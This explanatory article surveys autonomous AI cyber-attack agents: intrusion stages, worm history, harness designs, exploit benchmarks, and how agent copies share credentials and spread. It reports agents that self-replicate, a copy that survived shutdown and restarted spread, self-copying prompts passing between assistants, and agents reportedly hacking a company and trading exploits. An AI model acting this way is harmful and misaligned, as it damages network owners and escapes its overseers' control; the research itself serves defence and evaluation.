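# Autonomous cyber-attack agents: how they break in, learn and spread between networks, and what limits them

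## From fixed-code worms to attack agents

An autonomous cyber-attack agent, or attack agent, is software in which an AI model chooses the targets, method and each next step of a cyber-attack without a human operator. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces text in reply. Other software turns these replies into actions on real machines. An attack agent can examine a network, find a weak machine, break in and search it for ways to reach other machines. Some designs also install a copy of the agent on that machine, and the copy repeats the process.

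People have long broken into networks by hand, and worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have troubled the internet since 1988. Until recently an attacker had to choose between the two, a trade-off described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). A skilled team can tailor an attack to one victim, but the work is slow and expensive, so teams mostly target victims worth the expense. A worm costs its author almost nothing per extra victim, but it can only break into machines with the flaws its author prepared for. An attack agent could in principle combine the tailoring with the low cost.

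### The stages of an intrusion

In this example, an invented company runs an online shop from its own web server, with a file server, a few dozen laptops and a customer database behind it. Security staff call each of these machines a host. An outside intruder wants the database.

The intruder starts with discovery, finding out which hosts answer over the internet and which services they offer. A service is any program that waits for other machines to contact it. The web server answers, and its replies show that it runs an old version of its shop software. That version has a vulnerability, a flaw or misconfiguration that lets someone do what the system should forbid. The software's maker announced the flaw two months ago and released a patch, a corrected piece of code, but the company never installed it. A vulnerability that is public but often still unpatched is called a one-day. A zero-day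 is a vulnerability that the people who could fix it do not yet know about.

An exploit is code, or a series of actions, that turns a vulnerability into access. An exploit for the shop software gives the intruder first access, or a foothold. The intruder can then run commands on the web server, but only with the shop software's narrow rights. Going from there to administrator control is called privilege escalation. At this company, a nightly maintenance job runs with administrator rights but is set up so that any account on the host can alter it, and the intruder alters it to gain administrator control.

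An administrator can read every file on the host, and one file holds the password that the web server uses to save its backups to the file server. The intruder logs in to the file server with that password. A password, key or token that proves identity to a system is called a credential, and it works for whoever has it. Using one host to reach others is called lateral movement. The file server holds last night's copy of the customer database, which is what the intruder was after, and the intruder takes it. A different intruder might have encrypted the files and demanded money.

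Only one of these steps exploited a bug that a patch would have fixed. The maintenance job and the stored password were the result of ordinary carelessness, and the file server's software worked as designed. Segmentation, dividing a network so that a host can reach only the machines it needs, would have kept the intruder off the laptops. It would not have protected the database, because the web server needed access to the file server.

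Real intrusions are less orderly. A foothold sometimes comes with administrator rights, so the intruder doesn't need to escalate privileges. The intruder also returns to discovery on each new host, since different machines are visible from there. To describe attacks in more detail, security teams use MITRE ATT&CK, a database of attackers' tactics and techniques. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used it to classify real attacks in which people had help from AI.

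### How a worm with fixed code spreads

A worm goes through much the same stages without a human operator. *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, a 2003 paper by the computer scientist Eugene Spafford, defines a worm as a program that can run independently and pass a fully working version of itself to other machines. A virus instead attaches itself to another program and cannot run without it.

Robert T. Morris, then at Cornell University, released his worm on the evening of 2 November 1988, when the internet had about 60,000 hosts. The worm could break into machines in several ways. The mail program sendmail had a testing option that let an incoming message carry commands in place of an address, and many sites had left it on. A service called finger, which gave out information about a machine's users, accepted a line of input without checking its length, so an overlong line spilled into neighbouring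 memory and could give the worm control. Some machines let listed partner machines log in without a password. On hosts it had already entered, the worm also guessed passwords. It tried variations on each user's name, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the machine's own spelling dictionary. Some sites reported that it quickly guessed more than half their passwords. The worm then tried the guessed passwords on other machines where the same person had an account.

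The worm reached 3,000 to 6,000 machines, by rough estimates. It did damage by infecting the same hosts repeatedly, so that copies accumulated until some hosts could do no other work. Its code contained no significant destructive instructions.

The Morris worm's code was fixed, but it read each host's files for the names of other hosts and for clues to passwords, and what it found determined where it went next. Morris had settled before release how the worm could use what it found. He had prepared it for two kinds of computer, the VAX and the Sun 3, but had written the finger attack only for the VAX. On a Sun, the same attack only crashed the finger program. Spafford remarks that correct code for the Sun would have taken hours to write, but the worm could not write it. No machine at the University of Pennsylvania was susceptible, yet the logs there recorded 210 attempts over twelve hours.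 Staff at Purdue University found that creating a directory with a particular name on a machine prevented infection, though a human intruder could have quickly got around this.

Defenders had to close the routes on Morris's list one by one. Programmers at Berkeley sent out a sendmail patch within twelve hours of the worm's discovery. On the afternoon of 3 November, Purdue staff saw patched machines become infected again because the other routes were still open. The final patches for sendmail and finger followed a day later, and by 8 November most machines were back on the internet. The patches did not fix weak passwords, and many systems still allowed password-free logins between partner machines when Spafford wrote fifteen years later.

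WannaCry, in May 2017, needed only one flaw. It combined a worm with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. Its exploit, EternalBlue, attacked the part of Windows that shares files over a network. The US National Security Agency had developed EternalBlue for its own use, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April 2017. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on 14 March with the security update *MS17-010* (2017), so WannaCry used a one-day, 59 days after the patch.

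WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) of its effect on the National Health Service in England. There it disrupted at least 80 of 236 hospital trusts and infected a further 603 organisations, nearly all of them family doctors' practices. The service estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were cancelled. Every infected organisation had Windows machines that lacked the relevant patch or were too old to receive it, and most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. The service's digital agency had sent critical alerts in March and April, and none of the 88 trusts it inspected before the attack had passed.

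A worm with fixed code has a remedy that anyone can identify and distribute, but distributing it can take longer than the worm needs to spread. WannaCry is often cited as proof that patching stops a worm, but it is better read as an example of this delay. Patched machines did resist it, but a researcher halted the outbreak the same day by registering a web address. WannaCry's code checked whether that address existed and went ahead only if it did not. A version without this check appeared some days later, when many more people had installed the patch.

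Fixed code also requires a worm's developer to find one method that works nearly everywhere. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI call such methods "elite exploits". These need no action by the user, give high privileges over the network and work against widely used software. The researchers consider them the main bottleneck for worms on the scale of WannaCry, which they estimate did about $1 billion of damage, or NotPetya, which did about ten times as much. In 2017 both worms got past this bottleneck by using leaked exploits that someone else had developed.

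### What a model in a harness changes

A language model only returns text, so it cannot attack anything by itself. To make an agent, a developer places the model in a harness, software that gives it tools, memory and a task structure. The harness sends the model a description of the current situation, and the model replies with an action. The harness then carries out the action on the network and includes the result in its next request. This loop continues until the agent achieves its goal or reaches the developer's step limit.

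The harness matters a great deal for small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Guan and colleagues report that without one, such a model attempts privilege escalation before it has a foothold, repeats exploits that have already failed, and loses passwords before it can use them because later output has filled the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. Their harness addresses these problems by storing credentials separately, checking that each stage is complete before the next begins, and dropping a line of attack after repeated failures. According to Guan and colleagues, small models looked harmless in earlier tests mainly because they lacked information, such as the exact form an attack must take, and a harness can supply much of it.

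WannaCry would try its single method on every Windows machine it could reach at the invented company, and would fail if the company had installed the March 2017 patch. An agent that tried the same method would also fail, but the failure would be added to what its model reads before choosing the next action, as would the web server's telltale replies and, later, the misconfigured maintenance job and the password in the file. Guan and colleagues call the older kind of attack "encoded logic" and the newer kind "generated logic".

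An attack agent can adapt in ways that a worm with more exploits cannot. Some worms carried several exploits, and an author could pack in thousands, which would put more machines at risk. But each exploit in such a library targets a known flaw in a known product, and nobody publishes one for a single company's maintenance job. The steps of an intrusion also have to fit together. If an intrusion takes four steps and each offers twenty plausible actions, there are 160,000 possible sequences, and which of them makes sense depends on what the earlier steps turned up. A prepared exploit fails when it meets an unexpected configuration, as the finger attack did on the Suns, whereas a model can read the error message and try a variation.

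The line between fixed-code worms and attack agents is not sharp. The harness of Guan and colleagues also contains a library, with written guidance on attack techniques and descriptions of documented vulnerabilities, and it gives the model the parts that suit the target. Many of an agent's techniques will be old and well known. An agent also still needs to find a weakness or an exposed credential to break into a host, so each patch still removes a way in. Two patches fixed the software bugs that the Morris worm used, and one fixed the bug that WannaCry used. Defenders have no such short list for an agent, because nobody can specify in advance which weaknesses will matter.

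### Four things that share the label

Writers use "AI worm" and "AI hacking" for at least four things, which differ in who or what chooses the next step and in what, if anything, gets copied.

In the most familiar case, a human hacker picks the victim and runs the operation, while an AI model writes code, explains errors or looks for flaws. The worms in Halstead and Righetti's title belong in this category. In their scenario, AI helps people develop elite exploits, but the worm those people release could be fixed code with no AI in it, so their damage estimates do not apply to agents. How much the human decides varies. In September, Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reported under the heading "From assistant to orchestrator" on criminals, suspected state groups and political activists who had used Claude in cyber operations.

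At the far end of that scale, an agent carries out a single intrusion from discovery to the goal with no person choosing its steps. It still runs on the machine where someone started it, and the attack ends when the agent stops. Much of the research on such agents aims to automate penetration testing, in which a company pays people to attack its own network.

An agent that also copies itself installs a working agent on the host it has taken over. The new agent picks its own targets, so switching off the first no longer ends the attack. The copy needs a model to do its reasoning, so it must either run one on captured hardware or reach one elsewhere, which Morris's small program never had to do. In October 2026, *AI Worms* (Mousicos, 2026) credited Anthropic with identifying this threat and repeated the company's warning that AI worms were "months away". By then, Guan and colleagues had already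 published results from an AI worm they ran inside a sealed test network. The two statements are consistent if the warning refers to worms spreading on the internet.

A self-copying prompt is a much smaller piece of text, for instance in an email, that instructs any AI assistant reading it to copy the text into the messages it sends, where the next assistant will read it. It spreads between AI applications through their intended functions and doesn't have to break into the computers they run on. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems (2026)* distinguishes a worm that carries only a fixed prompt of this kind from one that works out its attack on each target as it runs. By that test, the self-copying prompt is closer to the Morris worm than to an attack agent, even though it depends on language models.

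## Finding weaknesses and breaking in

To get onto a host, an attack agent has to find a weakness and then exploit it. Finding one takes educated guesswork, because an open port, a version number and an odd error message mean little separately but together can point to a particular flaw. Breaking in means getting an exploit to work on that particular system, with its own settings and missing components, often after several failed attempts. A model can be good at one task and poor at the other. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, it found that the model had improved at identifying software vulnerabilities but was well behind the company's Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

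The kind of weakness determines whether finding it or exploiting it is harder. At the invented company, the flaw in the shop software is listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. An agent that reads the version number in the web server's replies can look up the flaw, and somebody may already have published an exploit, so most of the work is getting the exploit to run. The maintenance job has no CVE entry, so the agent has to notice that any account can alter it. The agent then has to build almost nothing, because altering a file is an ordinary action, as is logging in with an unchanged factory password.

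Tests built from published flaws show a good deal about how well an agent can break in, but less about how well it can find weaknesses. A live network contains both published and unpublished flaws, and nobody has a complete list of them.

### ARTEMIS on a live university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested ten security professionals and several AI agents on the computer science network of a large research university. The network had about 8,000 hosts, mostly Unix machines, and everyone started with a student's access rights. The university defends the network with monthly vulnerability scans and strict rules on patching. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours' work. Their own agent, ARTEMIS, had a supervising model that assigned tasks to sub-agents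 and a separate module that checked findings before submission. It ran for sixteen hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

Each valid finding earned points for severity, from 1 for useful information to 8 for a critical flaw. It also earned points for technical complexity, which was the sum of how difficult the flaw was to detect and how difficult it was to exploit. A participant who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost a fifth of the exploitation points.

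One version of ARTEMIS, which used a mixture of models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, came second overall and beat nine of the ten professionals. It submitted 11 findings, of which 9 were valid. It would have come third on a simple count of valid findings, because two professionals had 13 each. A second version, which ran entirely on OpenAI's GPT-5, also submitted 11 findings, but only 6 were valid, and it came seventh. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no false findings.

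The two versions also differed in price. The study's best-known claim, made in its abstract, is that "certain ARTEMIS variants" cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The $18 version ran on GPT-5, and five of its eleven reports were false alarms. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional. Over the ten hours that counted, the cheaper version cost about $30 per valid finding and the better one $66. Neither figure includes the staff who watched the agents throughout or the time spent sorting true findings from false ones.

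ARTEMIS raised some false alarms because it misread how a web page responded. It tried default passwords, received the status code that normally means success, and reported that it had logged in. The page had sent it back to the login form, which a person looking at a screen would have seen at once. Such errors probably matter less to a criminal, who doesn't need a clean report, than to a company paying for a security test. But an agent that acts on a false login will still waste its next steps.

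Working without a screen also hurt ARTEMIS in one case and helped it in another. Eight of the ten professionals found a remote-console web page that let them take control of Windows machines without a password. ARTEMIS struggled with the graphical page, so it looked up the product online, reported some lesser misconfigurations and moved on. Modern browsers refused to open an old server-management page because its encryption was outdated. The professionals gave up on it, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in using text commands. ARTEMIS could also follow several leads at once by running up to eight sub-agents, whereas one of the strongest professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

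Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints, in varying detail, about four flaws that professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each flaw with at least one hint, though it needed the most detailed hint to find a flaw in a login page's database query. They concluded that ARTEMIS was limited more by recognising weaknesses than by exploiting them. The evidence is thin because they tested only four flaws, with one run at each level of hint, but earlier work on published flaws had suggested the same thing.

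The harness made a large difference. GPT-5 in OpenAI's general coding agent, Codex, stopped within twenty minutes and outscored only two professionals. Anthropic's Claude Code refused the task, although ARTEMIS used the same Claude model without a refusal. The comparison with professionals is limited because only ten took part and the test was shorter than the usual one to two weeks. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked.

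### The Fudan test of 300 servers

Nobody knows how many flaws a live network has, so nobody can say what share of them an agent missed. *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which that share can be measured. The researchers, based mainly at Fudan University in Shanghai, chose 30 open-source software flaws, published between 2015 and 2025, that each let an intruder run commands on the server remotely. They installed each flawed service on ten servers. Five of these servers also ran one service with no known flaw, and the other five ran three such services.

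The agent received the server's address and nothing else about it. It had general tools for scanning a network and identifying web software, and Metasploit, a widely used public collection of ready-made exploits. It succeeded if it opened a working command session on the server within around forty minutes and forty steps. Each model had three tries at each server, and one success was enough.

All 19 models broke into some servers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, breaking into 69.3% of the simpler servers and 68.7% of the more crowded ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 was close behind. Kimi K2 Thinking, the strongest open-weight model in the test, succeeded on about half. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, came last with 12.0% and 10.7%. Models that scored higher on LiveBench, a broad test of language models' abilities, generally broke into more servers (the correlation was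 0.89 for the simpler servers and 0.83 for the more crowded ones). The newest model in the test dates from December 2025, so current models would probably do better.

Adding services without vulnerabilities to a server lowered the average success rate across models only slightly, from about 39% with one such service to 36% with three. Some agents used up their whole allowance attacking these services, but for most models a few distractions were not the main obstacle.

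A ready-made exploit helped the most. Luo and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro Preview broke into a server through a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The flaw became public in April 2025, three months after the model's training data ended, and the researchers present the case as exploitation of a vulnerability unknown to the model. The model recognised Langflow, searched for it by name in Metasploit, a collection of exploits, and launched one that somebody else had written. An agent can therefore use a new one-day as soon as somebody adds an exploit for it to Metasploit, with no new training, but the case doesn't show that the model could have worked out the attack itself.

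Inadequate tools caused 46% of the failures. Metasploit had no exploit for some flaws. In other cases, the scanning tools failed to identify the software on a server. They labelled one site as generic PHP, a common language for websites, and missed the vulnerable framework the site was built on. Another 42% happened because the agents used the tools badly. Some scanned only part of a server and missed the flawed service. Some searched for an exploit by exact version number and found nothing, when they would have found it by searching for the product's name alone. Others chose the wrong exploit from several for the same product and kept changing its settings until they ran out of time. Even the right exploit could fail if the server lacked a small program the exploit needed.

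Luo and colleagues conclude that tools and their use hold back the best models more than reasoning does. That seems too generous to the models' reasoning, since a good human tester would drop an exploit after several failures, and deciding when to do so is surely a matter of reasoning. Agents did sometimes move on from failed attacks. One running on Qwen3-235B gave up on a secure login service after three attempts, tried two unsuccessful attacks on a database, then found a third exploit and got in after fixing an error in its settings.

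### From a published flaw to a working exploit

When no ready-made exploit exists, the agent has to write one. In April 2024, Richard Fang and three colleagues at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign tested this on 15 one-day vulnerabilities. An agent running on GPT-4 exploited 87% of them when it had the published description of the flaw, but only 7% when it had to find the flaw itself. No other model they tried exploited any.

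Later benchmarks split the work into finer steps. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) scored detecting, exploiting and patching as separate tasks, using 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards of $10 to $30,485. *CyberGym* (2025) tests a narrower task on 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. The agent receives a program's source code and a description of a flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. In June 2025 the best agents scored about 20%. In August 2026 an agent called Whitzard scored 91.2% and ranked second, according to CGAIG's *Fudan Team Ranks Second Globally in Latest International AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026). Yang Min, who also worked on the 300-server test, leads the team that developed it. An earlier version had scored 68.9%. The newer one gives the model facts computed while the program runs, such as which parts of the code an input can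 reach.

Triggering a flaw often only crashes the program, which gives an intruder no access. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can turn a known flaw into an attack that runs code with rights it should not have. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To prove the attack works, it must retrieve a secret it could not otherwise reach. AI judges then check that it used the flaw it was given. The 898 flaws come from ordinary programs, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and V8 (the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code).

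Many such flaws let an attacker read or write slightly outside the area of memory a program should use. The attacker uses that error to learn how the memory is laid out, then to control more of it, and finally to make the program run code the attacker chooses. In one run, GPT-5.4 started from a five-line input that crashed a developers' test build of V8 but produced only a harmless error message in the ordinary build. The agent worked out which property of the input mattered, changed it until the ordinary build also read memory it should not have, and then gained full control.

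Standard defences are meant to break this chain. Some place code and data at unpredictable addresses, and others keep a corrupted part of the program from reaching the rest. In the table, the number before each arrow is how many flaws a model exploited within two hours with the defences off. The number after it is how many of those the model could still exploit when Wang and colleagues turned the defences on.

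| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |

The defences stopped most of the successful attacks, including GPT-5.4's attack on V8. They were much more effective against weaker models than against Mythos Preview, which kept 29% of its exploits. Mythos Preview was also still adding exploits well after two hours, while Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no further progress after half an hour.

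Scores have risen quickly since May 2026, when Mythos Preview's 157 exploits were 17.5% of the total. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* gives 42.4% for the model, which was released that autumn, and 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In November, Radar Digital reported a score of 48.5% for OpenAI's specialised security model (*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym*, 2026). OpenAI tested Astra and Sol without the benchmark's six-hour time limit, but reports that this made little difference because both models work fast enough.

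A model may also have read about old flaws during training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another test of writing exploits for known flaws, so OpenAI assembled a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on these, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed a limit on the number of steps. Astra's knowledge of the older flaws may explain part of its drop, but how much is unclear because some of the new flaws may be impossible to exploit under the test's rules.

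### Zero-days

An agent attacking a zero-day has no description or exploit to work from. Agents have nevertheless found new flaws while working on known ones. During OpenAI's test on the summer's V8 flaws, Astra found and used two unreported ones. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview retrieved 226 secrets, 69 of them through a different flaw from the one it was given, and GPT-5.5 retrieved 210, 90 of them through a different flaw. Usually the agent had found a more useful flaw close by. In rarer cases it rejected the given flaw as useless and searched the program for another. Not all of the different flaws used in ExploitGym were zero-days, since the programs were old versions and the models may have had information about other flaws in them.

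Agents find far more flaws when they search for them deliberately. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a system of agents that search the Linux kernel's code for flaws, confirm them, assess whether an attacker could exploit them and write patches. One run confirmed 948 privilege-escalation flaws for $1.2 million in model use, or about $1,270 each. Such a flaw gives an intruder more control over a host, but only after they have got onto it by other means. The agents also had the source code, which anyone attacking Linux would have but someone attacking a company's private software would not.

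OpenAI rates Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. A model meets that level if it can find and exploit zero-days (previously unknown flaws) of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a high-level goal. Expert-led tests found that Astra, without its safeguards, could use zero-days to run code in hardened browsers. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, gave the model security goals on systems with no planted flaw and no prepared route. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". Astra can evidently find and exploit some zero-days in well-defended software, but it cannot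 do so on demand against every target.

### What a benchmark success leaves out

Every target in the Fudan test had a serious flaw that the researchers knew could be exploited. Many servers on the internet may have no such flaw, so the 69% success rate doesn't show what share of them an agent could break into.

Benchmarks also provide information that an attacker would have to find. ExploitGym supplies the flaw, its trigger and the source code. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) makes discovery part of the task in a benchmark of 920 flaws. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a test that also withholds source code and hints. Agents must complete four stages on each of 100 private web targets. As of late November, the top model, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22. BB Arena, a commercial service, had not tested Anthropic's stronger Fable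 models, so 22 is not the best that any model could do, but it is far below 91%.

Scoring an agent on the best of several attempts makes it look more dependable than it is. An agent that breaks into a server in 30% of attempts has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target* (2026) measured how much results vary between runs, using 400 runs against a single target, 100 for each of four smaller models. Google's Gemini Flash-Lite exploited a flaw in the target's database queries in 92 runs and listed the contents of its file server in 85, but it downloaded files in 32 and read the credentials in 2. A small Qwen model exploited the database flaw in 44 runs and read the credentials in 60. An attacker who can retry freely doesn't need a dependable agent, but each failed attempt gives defenders another chance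 to notice the attack.

These tests rarely include a defender who is watching. ExploitGym and the Fudan test also end once the agent controls one machine, which is often only the start of an intrusion.

Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with safety filters off. When they turned on OpenAI's default filters for GPT-5.5, 88% of attempts ended before the agent had used a single tool, and the rest got no further than reconnaissance. Sceptics cited by Epoch AI, a research group, point out that GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release led to no catastrophe. The filters may partly explain this. However, Wang and colleagues used ordinary prompts and did not test how well the filters resist attempts to get round them, and anyone running an open-weight model faces no such filters.

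Benchmarks can also understate the danger. ExploitGym counts an exploit as a failure if it uses a flaw other than the intended one, even though a real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. Its agents also had no specialised tools for exploitation and only one attempt at each task.

### The race between exploit and patch

When a flaw is published, attackers can start working on an exploit, and organisations have to install the patch. The patch helps attackers because it shows which code was wrong. WannaCry arrived 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and attackers have become much faster since. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, calculated that the average time from patch to first exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. This average covers only the small minority of flaws that attackers went on to exploit, and it excludes zero-days.

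Repair is slower. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws it examined in firewalls, remote-access gateways and similar equipment at the edge of a network over the year, and that the median time to fix them was 32 days. Both measurements predate the strongest current agents. They also cover different sets of flaws, so the difference between them is not a reliable measure of how far repair lags.

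Agents could further shorten the time attackers need to exploit a newly announced flaw. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5's successful runs took 50 minutes on average and cost about $23 each in model use. Most attempts failed, and the agents started with an input that triggered the flaw, which an attacker working from a new announcement may lack. Still, at that price an attacker can afford to try every new flaw in a popular product on the day it becomes public.

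Agents can also write patches. In BountyBench, OpenAI's Codex fixed 90% of the flaws but exploited only 32.5%, and Claude Code fixed 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. But defenders often spend longer on steps other than writing the patch, such as learning that the flaw affects their systems, testing the new version and perhaps taking a service offline to install it. Even the university in the ARTEMIS study, with its strict rules, scanned for vulnerabilities only once a month.

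Much cybercrime doesn't depend on this race, and zero-days are needed even less often. Lin and colleagues, citing Mandiant and Verizon, write that most real breaches come from stolen credentials, chains of misconfigurations, phishing and unpatched flaws. In Verizon's 2025 figures, intruders got in by exploiting a software flaw in about 20% of breaches. That figure covers both one-days and zero-days, so at most about a fifth of the breaches can have begun with a zero-day. The self-spreading agent built by Guan and colleagues likewise relied on vulnerabilities common in corporate networks. Zero-days matter most against organisations that patch quickly and configure their systems well. Other organisations already have many weaknesses open to an agent that can recognise a known flaw or a careless setting.

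## Learning from compromised machines

Once an attack agent has broken into a host, it can use what it finds there in its next step, as with the file server's password at the invented company. Writers often call this learning, but it does not change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that its developer set during training and that shape its behaviour. The model receives the agent's findings only as text from the harness.

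"Learning" can also mean three other things. Copies of an agent can share what they find, an agent can look up flaws that became public after its model's training ended, and someone can retrain the model, which does change its weights.

| Kind of learning | What it stores | Who can use it | How long it stays valid | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes kept during one attack | Command results, failed attempts, theories about the target | The agent that made them | Until the target changes | Tests and real intrusions |
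| Findings shared between copies | Passwords, exploits, lists of remaining targets | Every copy that can reach the shared store | A password works until someone changes it, an exploit until someone installs the patch | Tests and a real intrusion |
| Published information | Descriptions of flaws and how to exploit them | Anyone | As long as unpatched systems remain, often for years | Tests |
| Changes to the weights | A modified model | Every agent that runs the modified model | Indefinitely, though its knowledge ages | Laboratory training |

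### Notes kept during an attack

An agent's notes begin as a running record of its commands and their results. This record must fit in the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can read at once, and a single scan can produce pages of output. Models also perform worse as the window fills. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* that accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the window was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full.

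A harness can help by sorting the record. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of AI penetration testing, describes an arrangement in which the raw record supports the current decision while the harness moves the important parts into a longer-lasting store. The harness then has to select those parts before anyone knows what the attack will need.

Deng and colleagues also examined 200 failed runs by five penetration-testing agents. In 18% of them, the agent had lost track of something it had found, typically a credential it discovered early and no longer had when it needed to log in. Missing tools, missing knowledge and badly formed commands explained 42%. In the remaining 40%, the agent committed too soon to one line of attack, kept exploring without attacking, or completed separate stages without linking them.

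In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of PentestGPT, a penetration-testing agent, a record of everything it had already explored, to see whether this would help. The newer version, running on Claude Opus 4.8, broke into all three practice machines with or without the record. The older version, running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, was tested with the record on only one machine, which it could already break into, and the record nearly tripled its thinking time per step.

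This is weak evidence against the usefulness of memory. The newer version already stored every finding in a database and never repeated a search on such short tasks, so there was no repetition for the extra notes to prevent. The machines also have public walkthroughs that the models may have seen in training.

The older version got stuck in three runs on the other two machines, and in each it had information it could have used. In one run it found a file whose name was the password it needed, but it tried the decoy text inside the file instead, then spent about ten rounds guessing logins. In another it did forget that it had already analysed a recording of network traffic and analysed it again, but that run ended because the agent misread a later clue.

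Lovelace and colleagues then ran the newer version, with Claude Opus 5, three times on a longer task. Each run used up its 60 decisions without getting in. The agent never repeated a task exactly, but it kept splitting its work on the same two services into smaller checks, and in two of the runs it never attempted an exploit. Six stuck runs are too few to be sure, but a harness can apparently prevent much of the forgetting, while getting an agent to act on what it remembers looks harder.

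### What copies share

Notes become more useful when several agents can read them. In the self-spreading agent built by Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto, each copy sent the credentials it found to a shared store. Another copy could then use a password found moments earlier to log in to a different host. Each new copy also received a list of the remaining targets, and copies reserved hosts so that no two attacked the same one.

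Agents can share failures as well. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) describes agents that work in parallel on a single exploitation problem, each following a different route. When one of them disproves an idea, a shared memory prevents the others from testing it again. The memory also stores the evidence and intermediate results from each milestone an agent reaches, so later agents can build on them without repeating the whole search.

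Agents have also shared information outside tests. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was running hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they coordinated on a shared message board. Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI's agents reportedly shared exploits with each other through a messaging board* that they passed exploits to one another.

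A shared store can also spread mistakes. In 66% of the Toronto agent's failed exploitation attempts, the agent had identified the right flaw and chosen a suitable technique, but the exploit code or tool settings were faulty. If a copy records only that the technique failed, every other copy may avoid an attack that would have worked with the right code or settings. If a copy reported a login that had not happened, as ARTEMIS did, the others would waste steps on a password that never worked.

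One safeguard is to store the evidence with each conclusion. The newer version of PentestGPT accepts an observation into its database only if it is an exact extract from real output. This keeps out invented findings but not misread ones. The decoy password that misled the older version was real text from a file, so it would have passed the check.

Agents that share what they learn avoid repeating each other's work. They are also more likely to fail in the same way, because one agent's wrong conclusion can spread to the others.

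### Credentials and general lessons

A found credential is often more useful than a general lesson because the agent can use it directly. To use a lesson such as "maintenance jobs are often badly protected", an agent has to find such a job, recognise the mistake and work out how to exploit it, and it can fail at each step. With a file server's password, it only has to log in.

An accident in the Toronto experiment showed how much administrator passwords can speed up an agent's spread. In one run the researchers mistakenly included a file of these passwords for the test network with the agent's code. The agent found them, its copies shared them, and the infection spread much faster than usual. The model was the same as in the other runs, so the faster spread came from the passwords, not greater skill. After 80 hours the researchers stopped the copies but missed one. Because the passwords still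 worked, that copy was able to set off a second wave across the network. Guan and colleagues left this run out of their results, since few real intruders will be handed every password.

A new credential can also make an abandoned attack route workable. When the agent built by Deng and colleagues finds one, it reconsiders the routes it had given up on.

Credentials work only on certain systems, though, and they go out of date. The file server's password is useless at another company, unless somebody reused it there, and it stops working when an administrator changes it. Some access tokens expire within hours. The agent can't always tell from a rejected login whether the password is old, belongs to a different account or was copied wrongly. If it keeps trying, it may lock the account, which also alerts the defenders. A well-designed harness would therefore record where and when each credential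 last worked.

General lessons last longer than details from a single test. *AWE* (2026) describes a website-testing agent that stores both. During a test, it records which inputs it has tried and how the site responded. Between tests, it keeps broader patterns, such as ways past a site's filters that worked before. The paper compares this to the experience a human attacker gains from repeated work on similar systems.

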